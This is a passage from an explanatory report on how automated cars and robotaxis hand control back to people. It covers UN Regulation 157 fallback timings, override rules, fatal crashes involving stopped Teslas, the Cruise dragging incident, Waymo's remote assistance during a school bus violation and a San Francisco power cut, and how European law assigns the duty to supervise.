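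Partial automation has shown no clear safety benefit, though this does not prove that it causes more crashes than it prevents. Emergency braking can intervene while a person is driving, without giving them an automated system to supervise. The main reason to add hands-free steering is therefore convenience, and the monitor has to keep the feature from making the driver less safe.

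## What the machine does when the person does not respond or overrides it

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies what a moving Level 3 car must do after its monitoring system detects that the driver is asleep. It covers systems that steer and control speed on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the current one, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. Four supplements followed by the end of 2025. Their summaries in *UN R157*, on the online vehicle-rule register GlobalAutoRegs, list no change to the timings below.

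### From the request to a standstill

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, suspend films and other distractions on its own screens, and keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre with the hazard lights on, if the driver has not taken over |
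| At standstill | Switch the system off and stay put until a person acts |

The ten seconds are a minimum, so that the car does not brake to a halt while a slower driver is still getting ready. During that time it may slow down, but it may stop only if something like an obstacle or a queue requires it. It must also deal with any hazard, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, whether or not the driver has responded. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

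The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, a little over half the rate of the hard braking in the earlier examples. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. When the end of the automated stretch is known in advance, for example because the driver's route leaves the motorway, the car must be able to stop before that point if the driver never responds. So unless it slows down earlier, it must make the request at least 524 metres ahead. For roadworks or a sudden downpour, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, however late that is.

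If a driver loses consciousness, the car may not issue a takeover request for some time. The regulation treats drivers as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed their availability within the last 30 seconds. The car then gives a warning, and must issue a takeover request if the warning goes on for 15 seconds. With the ten-second wait, the car could drive itself for 55 seconds before it starts to stop, covering almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. A manufacturer can shorten this delay by having the car treat closed eyes as a sign of trouble straight away.

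### Stopping in a live lane

The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or the lane the car is already in. Only systems that work above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. Even a system with this ability may be unable to change lanes if there is no gap in the traffic or if the sensor needed to detect a gap is no longer working.

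When a car stops in its lane, safety depends on the drivers behind noticing it. At 65 mph they cover 100 metres in about three and a half seconds, and some of them are supervising automation of their own. The stopped car is then the same kind of hazard as the Honda in San Antonio, one that partial automation handles badly.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 may be examples. On the evening of 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup hit the back of another 2020 Model 3 that was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died.

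Neither crash was publicly linked to driver assistance until the end of August 2026, when *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using FSD/Autopilot* (Electrek) and *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) matched them to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In both reports, Tesla gives the car's speed as 0 mph and the status of its Level 2 system as "Verified Engaged". The match is based on details such as place, model and time. For the Florida crash, the time in Tesla's report is within minutes of the time police gave.

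Tesla withheld three details from both reports as confidential business information: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's operating domain (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD, why they stopped, how long they had been stopped, or whether they had warned their drivers.

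Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, a fault Tesla owners have often reported, or that the driver had a medical emergency. In the second case, the system could have stopped the car because the driver was not responding, so the fallback would have put the car in danger. The driver could also have braked. Pressing the brake switches FSD off, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, so this is less likely if the system was still on at impact. But the reporting rule covers any system in use within 30 seconds of a crash, so "Verified Engaged" may not mean that FSD was still on at impact. Tesla has data from both cars that could probably show which explanation is right.

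### Cruise: moving after a collision

Pulling off the road avoids this danger, but the car has to detect correctly whether it is safe to move. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

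Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The car therefore tried to clear the lane, which is reasonable after a light side impact and is what its designers intended for that kind of crash. One camera had a view of the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

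Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. The UN regulation sets a similar standard for Level 3 cars. They must respond, for example by stopping, to any collision that legally requires a response and that a careful human driver would notice. They must also issue a takeover request so that a person can find out what happened, whereas Cruise's car had nobody on board who could get out and check.

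The crash shows a weakness in any fallback that involves more than stopping. The car has to choose between staying and moving just after something has gone wrong, when a sensor may be damaged or a person may be too close for the cameras to see properly. If an error in the perception model caused the emergency, the model may well make another. Staying still requires much less perception, but it can leave the car in a lane of traffic, as in Florida and Arizona. The cost of the fallback in the deferral rule therefore can't be one fixed number. After contact with a person or an unknown object, it makes sense for the car to stay still until somebody has checked, even in traffic. If it has hit nothing and can detect a clear shoulder, it should usually pull onto it.

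### Overrides

An override is a handover that the person starts. The car has no time to prepare for it, and its software has to determine from a movement of the wheel or a pedal whether the person means to take over. A driver can also move the wheel by accident, for example by knocking it with a knee or slumping onto it while asleep.

The UN regulation therefore distinguishes between overriding the system, which gives the driver's input priority while the system stays on, and switching it off. Apart from using the off switch, a driver can do the following:

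| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Steers firmly while holding the wheel | The system switches off |
| Brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, enough to override the system | The system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system, without holding the wheel | The driver controls the braking, and the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request |
| Presses the accelerator without holding the wheel | The system may allow it within limits, and it keeps steering and issues a takeover request |
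| Takes hold of the wheel after a request while looking at the road | The system switches off |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a request while looking at a phone | The system stays on |

In the last two rows, the car has to check where the driver is looking as well as whether a hand is on the wheel. A driver who steers or brakes decisively gets control in any case, though the force needed to override the steering may depend on whether they seem attentive. The car may also weaken or ignore an input that is about to cause a collision.

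### When only part of the system drops out

In the third and fourth rows of the table, the driver has taken over the speed but not the steering. This is possible because driving automation usually consists of separate functions. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, combines a cruise control that manages speed and distance with a steering function called Autosteer, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

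When a driver presses the accelerator to hurry through a gap, the car may no longer brake for the vehicle ahead. The steering wheel still turns by itself, which suggests that the automation is on. According to Tessie's *APP_w216_driverOverriding*, part of a third-party catalogue of Tesla alerts, the car displays "Cruise control will not brake" once the driver has held the accelerator for at least ten seconds. At 30 mph, the car covers 134 metres in that time. A driver who misses the change has the mode confusion that Sarter and Woods found among pilots, with the added difficulty that the driver may have changed the mode unintentionally.

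Under the UN regulation, a partial override can't last long, because pressing either pedal beyond a small threshold starts a takeover request. Either the driver then takes full control or the car eventually stops. When the system switches off, it also may not hand over to a lesser one, such as basic lane keeping, so a driver who has taken control should not find the car still steering. Emergency braking stays available. Level 2 systems do not have to meet these rules. If they did, many drivers would probably find a takeover request after every touch of the accelerator unbearable.

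### The Katy crash

On 19 June 2026, a driver was using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in a 2025 Tesla Model 3 on a residential street in Katy, Texas, where the speed limit is 30 mph. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn. The car went straight on and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. In its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the NTSB found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. It has not yet determined the probable cause.

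The driver told investigators that the last thing he remembered was using FSD on a highway, and that he then "passed out", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). If so, he may have believed until the crash that the car was driving, but the NTSB has not established this. Its preliminary report also leaves open whether the automatic steering was still on.

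There are at least three possible explanations. He may have lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that the pedal was still down after the crash, which would fit. However, medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. He may instead have sped up deliberately, since investigators found searches on his phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". But impatience with a cautious car doesn't explain driving into a house without braking. Electrek (2026) suggests that he tried to intervene, hit the accelerator instead of the brake and panicked. A driver whose feet have been idle may be more likely to make that mistake, but this is conjecture. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter.

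The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) draws the natural conclusion from the NTSB's finding, which suggests that the software did not command the acceleration. The finding does not settle whether a car should accelerate when the driver fully presses the pedal on a street that ends at a row of houses.

Kang Lin, the tester near Shanghai, also used the accelerator to override his car, after it had braked for a damaged sign. If the car had ignored the pedal, he could not have corrected its mistake that way. But letting the driver override the car in the same way was disastrous in Katy. One compromise is to accept a brief press of the accelerator but limit the speed when the pedal stays down and several sensors detect something solid ahead. The UN regulation permits this kind of intervention but does not require it. Under its rules,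 accelerating while holding the wheel would normally have switched the system off, so a Level 3 car might have crashed in Katy in the same way.

### Sharing the controls

All of these designs switch control between the person and the machine, and many of the problems occur during the switch. In shared control, both act at once. Haptic shared control does this through touch. The driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel, and the car follows the combined result. The driver feels which way the system is steering and can follow it or push against it. An accelerator pedal can work the same way, pressing back against the foot as the car gets too close to the one ahead.

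Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2012), in *Haptic Shared Control*, argued that haptic shared control suits what people need from automation. The driver stays in continuous contact with the system, keeps the final say, and can gradually take more or less control by tightening or loosening their grip on the wheel. In the experiments they reviewed, people using haptic shared control often drove more accurately, with less effort and less need to look at the road. But the researchers found little evidence about long-term use, including whether drivers would come to rely on the guidance too much or lose skill.

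How hard the system pushes determines how much it helps and how much it gets in the way. In a simple version, the turning force it applies to the wheel is

K × (angle the system wants − actual angle of the wheel).

Suppose a driver wants to hold the wheel 10 degrees away from the angle the system has chosen, to give a stopped van more room. If K is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, the driver has to resist with 2 newton-metres, which on an ordinary steering wheel feels like a one-kilogram weight hanging from the rim. If K is 1, the driver needs five times as much force, and holding the wheel there becomes tiring. A higher K lets the system prevent a driver from drifting out of the lane, but it also makes the system harder to overrule when it has misread the lane markings.

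Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) measured this trade-off with 32 people in a driving simulator. In some drives the wheel gave continuous guidance, at one of two strengths, and in others it pushed back only when the car strayed more than half a metre from its path. Both kinds prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the middle of the lane, but the forces on the wheel indicated more conflict between driver and system. When the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, people who had been driving with the continuous kind briefly steered worse, while those with occasional guidance did not. So even shared control leaves the driver with a small handover problem if the system fails suddenly.

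A gradual exit can reduce that problem. The UN regulation allows a corrective steering function to fade out after a Level 3 system switches off, while the driver gets used to steering again. Fuchs and colleagues' finding on driver engagement also supports sharing control at Level 2. But sharing control wouldn't help if the driver had passed out, so the car would still need a way to stop by itself.

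In more recent systems, the person and the machine share decisions about where to go as well as the forces on the controls. SAFe-Copilot, for example, uses a model trained on images and text to infer a driver's intentions from their interventions and the surroundings, then arbitrates between the driver's plan and the car's. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe SAFe-Copilot alongside their own system for mobile robots in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*.

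In one system, the robot follows a planned path towards a known destination while an operator watches through its camera. If the operator sees something worth a detour, such as an injured person during a rescue, they push a joystick in that direction. The software predicts a cone-shaped area that the operator probably wants to reach, then plans a safe path into it and a route from there to the destination. The operator can let go of the joystick as soon as the new path looks right.

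Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten people and a real robot. Compared with direct control by joystick, the operators spent 60.4% less time giving commands, and the robot kept 13.2% further from obstacles. They also finished fastest on average with this method. A simpler shared-control method needed only slightly more input from the operator, so much of the reduction came from sharing control at all. The robot had a map of the area before it started. Operators could correct a wrong guess by pushing the joystick again, but they would have much less time to do that in a car on a motorway.

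## Remote staff who answer questions from driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi that gets stuck may need a remote operator to look through its cameras, but at most companies the operator has no joystick and can only give advice. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how this works. Their replies, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), describe the job in some detail.

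### One request from start to finish

In an example from Motional, a robotaxi is blocked at a pickup point. It stops and sends its view of the scene and a proposed plan to a remote centre. An agent there, who can see through the vehicle's outside cameras, approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get past. The software then checks the surroundings again, and the vehicle moves only if the way is clear. If the agent can't solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

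Waymo sends each request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question, such as whether the cabin is clean or how to get around an obstacle, according to its letter to Markey. On average, an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds", and the agent returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. The software stays in control while it waits and, Waymo writes, resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. It can also reject an agent's advice or delay following it. In one case Waymo filmed, an agent suggested a route, but the vehicle waited because a cyclist was about to ride into its path.

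Waymo's agents don't watch vehicles between requests, so they should be much less prone to the loss of attention that affects people who monitor automation. But an agent knows nothing about the scene until the question arrives. The captain of Air France 447 had a similar disadvantage when he returned to the cockpit, though a stopped taxi is usually in far less danger than his plane was.

### Driving from a distance

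Tesla lets its remote staff drive its vehicles, though its letter describes this as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla uses remote driving to move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it.

A remote driver has to steer and brake using images that are slightly out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report that Markey's office wrote from the replies, cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers nearly 9 metres in that time at 65 mph, but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so Tesla's limit makes sense.

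Three Teslas have crashed while a remote operator was driving, according to Electrek (2026). In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote operator drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade in Austin at 9 mph. The third crash was in Houston. Neither of the Austin cars had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. At 8 or 9 mph, a car travels little more than a metre in 300 milliseconds, so a delay of that length is probably not the whole explanation for the Austin crashes.

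Both Austin crashes happened before Tesla replied to Markey in March 2026, but Tesla did not answer his question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part. The details became public in May, when Tesla released crash descriptions it had kept confidential.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped vehicle to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. This comes close to driving, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

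### Delays, staffing and what the companies withheld

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The companies gave Markey's office different figures for how long a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and an agent.

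| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms (median) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office criticizes Waymo for using overseas agents, partly because of the longer delay. This objection is weak for remote assistance, because an extra 100 milliseconds each way matters little when a person needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. The office's objection to agents in the Philippines holding local rather than American driving licences is stronger, because some questions depend on knowing American road rules. Waymo says that it trains these agents on those rules and that only staff in the US handle the most complex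 cases, such as collisions.

All seven companies withheld how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility argued that companies measure requests differently, so comparing their numbers could mislead people. Motional disclosed only how the mix of its remote interactions had changed, not the total number. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

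The companies also argue that the number matters less because their vehicles can stay safe without an answer. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo cites its first 127 million driverless miles, in which it counted 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas.

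Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record measures that combination, since its vehicles had remote help throughout the miles in that record. Frequent requests for help would therefore not make the record worse. But they would show what an average over millions of ordinary miles can't, which is how much the service depends on enough people being free to answer.

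Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. At the February ratio of agents to vehicles, that fleet would need about 105 agents on duty, and the 20,000 vehicles planned by the end of 2027 would need about 470. Waymo expects to need fewer because its vehicles make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

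### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

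Three cars passed a school bus in the lane beside it. A Waymo vehicle sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo vehicle followed, and nobody was hurt.

The vehicle had been acting correctly until it received the agent's answer. The agent was in the US, so overseas staffing did not cause this mistake. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, and the mistake could have been due to a poor image, an awkward camera angle or haste.

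A remote agent has a narrower view than somebody at the scene. Mozannar and Sontag argued for deferring to a person because the person may know something the machine's input leaves out. An agent who relies on the vehicle's cameras sees at most what those cameras recorded, and has had less time than the vehicle to follow the scene. The agent may still be better at interpreting it, but the vehicle's designers should not assume so.

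Whether the software treats the answer as final or as evidence also matters. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 45 of those. In the other 100, agents correctly answer "No" 95 times. About a third of the "No" answers (45 of 140) are therefore wrong. Passing a bus while children are crossing is so much worse than waiting another minute that the vehicle should stay put after a single "No". If a second agent independently answered "No" as well, about 2% of those double "No" answers would still be wrong.

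All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The assurance is plausible when the software can detect the danger itself, as it did with the cyclist. It is much less plausible when the software requests help because its perception is uncertain, since it then has no reliable way to detect a wrong answer.

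The NTSB had published only preliminary findings by September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether a software update from late 2025 had stopped Waymo's vehicles from passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. The Austin school district has recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools have recorded six. NHTSA is treating the problem as a software defect, so bad advice from remote staff probably explains only part of it. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo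 pour des infractions*).

### The San Francisco power cut

In Austin, an agent answered quickly but wrongly. In San Francisco three weeks earlier, the answers came too late.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. That day the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

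There was little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from vehicles rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some vehicles stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In its filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and some had ordinary causes such as traffic. In over 96% of cases, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

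*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency says a stalled Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. It also says emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear vehicles that were already stuck.

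Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a vehicle that pauses in a live lane while it waits for help, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4. On that view, the remote agent is part of the fallback, regardless of how the company describes the role.

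### Why the queue grew so quickly

Waymo has not published its request rate, but illustrative numbers show how a backlog can form. If each agent takes 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. The table shows the demand from 3,000 vehicles.

| Each vehicle asks once every | Requests per minute | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100 | 50 |
| 21 minutes | about 140 | about 70 |
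| 10 minutes | 300 | 150 |

At 100 requests a minute, if requests arrive independently of each other, only about one in 200 arrives when every agent is busy. At 300 a minute, the queue at first grows by 160 vehicles a minute, then levels off because waiting vehicles do not send new requests. If each vehicle drives for ten minutes between requests, about 1,600 vehicles, more than half of the fleet, end up waiting for or receiving help at any time. Each request then takes more than 11 minutes from being sent to being resolved.

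A local problem can be enough to cause this. Suppose 829 vehicles are in a blackout, while the other 2,171 each still ask a question every half-hour and so use about 72 of the 140 available answers per minute. The vehicles in the blackout would use up the rest if each asked about once every 12 minutes, and a car crossing one dark signal after another could easily ask more often.

These numbers are favorable to the company, because some of the 70 agents also handle collisions and talk to the police, and strange scenes probably take longer than 30 seconds. If the average case took a minute, the agents could clear only 70 requests a minute and would fall behind even at the lowest rate in the table. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make such delays keep growing. He also noticed that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others.

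Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that vehicles there ask less often. The second change fits the queueing model by Saketos and colleagues, in which the machine should decide more for itself when the queue is long. Reducing the questions is safe only if the vehicles handle dark signals well without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they usually do, although agents had confirmed some of them. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and puts fewer robotaxis into service if the agents are overloaded.

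### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. Crandall and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working again.

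fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The 1 is added to count the machine the person is helping at that moment. If a taxi drives for 29.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 29.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 60, so 70 agents could support 4,200 vehicles. If it drives for 9.5 minutes before needing the same help, the fan-out drops to 20 and the same agents could support 1,400. Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per agent in February is between these two fan-outs.

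The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that each machine needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one, and that switching between machines takes no time. It also assumes that all machines are alike and that the help always works.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many drones one person could control. When they included the time drones spend waiting for an operator who is busy or has lost track of the situation, their estimates fell by up to 67%, mostly because of lost situation awareness. The estimate fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only handled exceptions.

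A shared pool of agents avoids much of the waiting. If each Waymo agent had their own 43 vehicles, and each vehicle asked for 30 seconds of help every half-hour, the agent would already be busy about 70% of the time when a request arrived. In a pool of 70 agents with the same workload per agent, somebody is nearly always free. But an agent with a fixed group of vehicles could get to know their surroundings, whereas a pooled agent starts each case with no background. Pooling also helps only while requests are independent, and a power cut makes vehicles ask for help at the same time.

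### Which machine gets help first

When there are too few people, somebody or something has to choose who gets help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), by members of the group behind ThriftyDAgger, sets out a family of methods for sharing a few operators among many learning robots. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The software gives every robot a priority score. A score of zero means that the robot needs no help.
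2. It assigns the available operators to the robots with the highest scores.
3. Each operator stays with a robot for a minimum time, or until they have reset it after a failure.
4. The robots learn from the operators' actions, and the software calculates new scores.

The designer can choose how to calculate the score. The researchers' version combines three signals: whether the robot has broken a constraint (for example, by falling over), how unfamiliar its situation is, and how likely it is to fail. In simulations with 100 robots, the fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort with this version as with the methods they compared it with. The simulated operators were trained controllers rather than people, so they did not get tired or need time to understand a new scene. The researchers also tested their version with four real robot arms and two remote operators.

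A robotaxi company could use the same approach with different scores. A vehicle blocking a fire engine, as one did on Grant Avenue in San Francisco during the power cut, should get help before one with a dirty seat, even if its request came later. However, Fleet-DAgger scores each robot separately, which may not be enough because, as Smith observed, robotaxis can block each other. If one stalled vehicle is holding up five others, answering its request first could free all six.

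## How the law divides the duty to supervise

A robotaxi company can share a few dozen remote agents among thousands of vehicles. If one vehicle runs a red light, the country and the level of automation determine who was legally required to be watching it. The simplest way to compare the rules is to ask who must be watching at each moment and when that duty passes to someone else.

| Rule | Who must watch while the system is on | When the duty passes | Status in December 2026 |
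|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, Level 2 | The driver | Never | In force |
| United States, Level 2 | The driver, under state traffic law | Never | No federal performance standard |
| Germany, Level 3 | Nobody constantly, but the driver must stay receptive | On a request, or when something is obviously wrong | In force |
| Germany, Level 4 | Nobody constantly, but a technical supervisor must respond to alerts | When the vehicle reports a problem | In force |
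| UK Automated Vehicles Act, person in the driver's seat | Nobody | When the time allowed after a request runs out, or the person takes over | Passed in 2024, not yet fully in force |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | The system | When a user who is ready takes over, if the design needs one | Open to objections until late January 2027 |

### Level 2: the duty stays with the driver

European authorities test and approve a Level 2 system before a carmaker can sell it, mainly under UN Regulation 171. The original text, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect on 22 September 2024. Its premise is that a Level 2 system assists drivers but never replaces them, so "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle".

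The manufacturer has to keep the driver engaged. Under the original text, the car must monitor both hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it must respond to a driver who looks away by these times at the latest:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Tell the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Escalate the warning, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
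| 18 s | Start to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 181 metres in the first five seconds and 650 metres in the full 18 seconds. Before the vote on these rules, Mütze (2024) argued in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that the car should have to act sooner. Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads.

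A shorter limit would not catch repeated short glances like those of the San Antonio driver, and Regulation 171 addresses them only vaguely. It counts a look at the road only if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds, the same minimum that Ford's monitor used. It also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as requiring a longer look back, but sets no number for that strategy. Two approved cars could therefore treat the same driver quite differently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2026 proposal to amend the regulation would clarify how cars assess whether a driver is watching.

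In the introduction to Regulation 171, the drafters acknowledge that drivers are likely to supervise less as a system gets better, and that a driver monitoring system cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". The drivers in Victor's experiments who hit an obstacle they were watching were probably disengaged in this way, and under the regulation they would have been responsible throughout.

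The driver also has to make up for what the system cannot do. For example, the drafters rely on the driver where a Level 2 system cannot follow a country's traffic rules. If a system cannot detect one of its own limits, the manufacturer must document this and convince the authority that the car is still safe. The car has to disable the system for the rest of the journey only after it has more than once begun to stop because the driver was unresponsive.

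### Tesla's approval in Europe

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. RDW says they may not read a newspaper, and that the car temporarily locks the system if they are repeatedly inattentive. It also warns that the European software is not comparable with the American version, so the crashes NHTSA is investigating are only indirect evidence about it.

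The system does not fit Regulation 171, so Tesla needed exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows for new technology that existing rules did not provide for. Tesla's *Article 39* page lists requests to let the car start manoeuvres by itself on highways and to leave out reminders to hold the wheel, as long as the camera can monitor the driver. Tesla argues that many paragraphs of Regulation 171 stop the system from taking safe actions it has learned from data. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, notes that authorities in Europe could already approve hands-free driving for motorways, and BMW and Ford have such approvals.

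According to The Next Web (2026), RDW's process took 18 months and included 4,500 tests on closed tracks and 1.6 million kilometres of data from European roads. Drivers must complete a tutorial and a quiz before first using the system. According to the same report, when a driver ignores the alerts, the system switches itself off and returns the steering to the driver, then brings the car to a controlled stop if there is still no response. If that is the order of events, the car returns the steering to a driver who has just shown that they are not paying attention.

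RDW says that strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance. Popa reported in September that RDW had sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't easily check this claim. ETSC objects to the approval's scope. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it told RDW that the system appears to exceed even the next planned expansion of Regulation 171. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it warned that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe.

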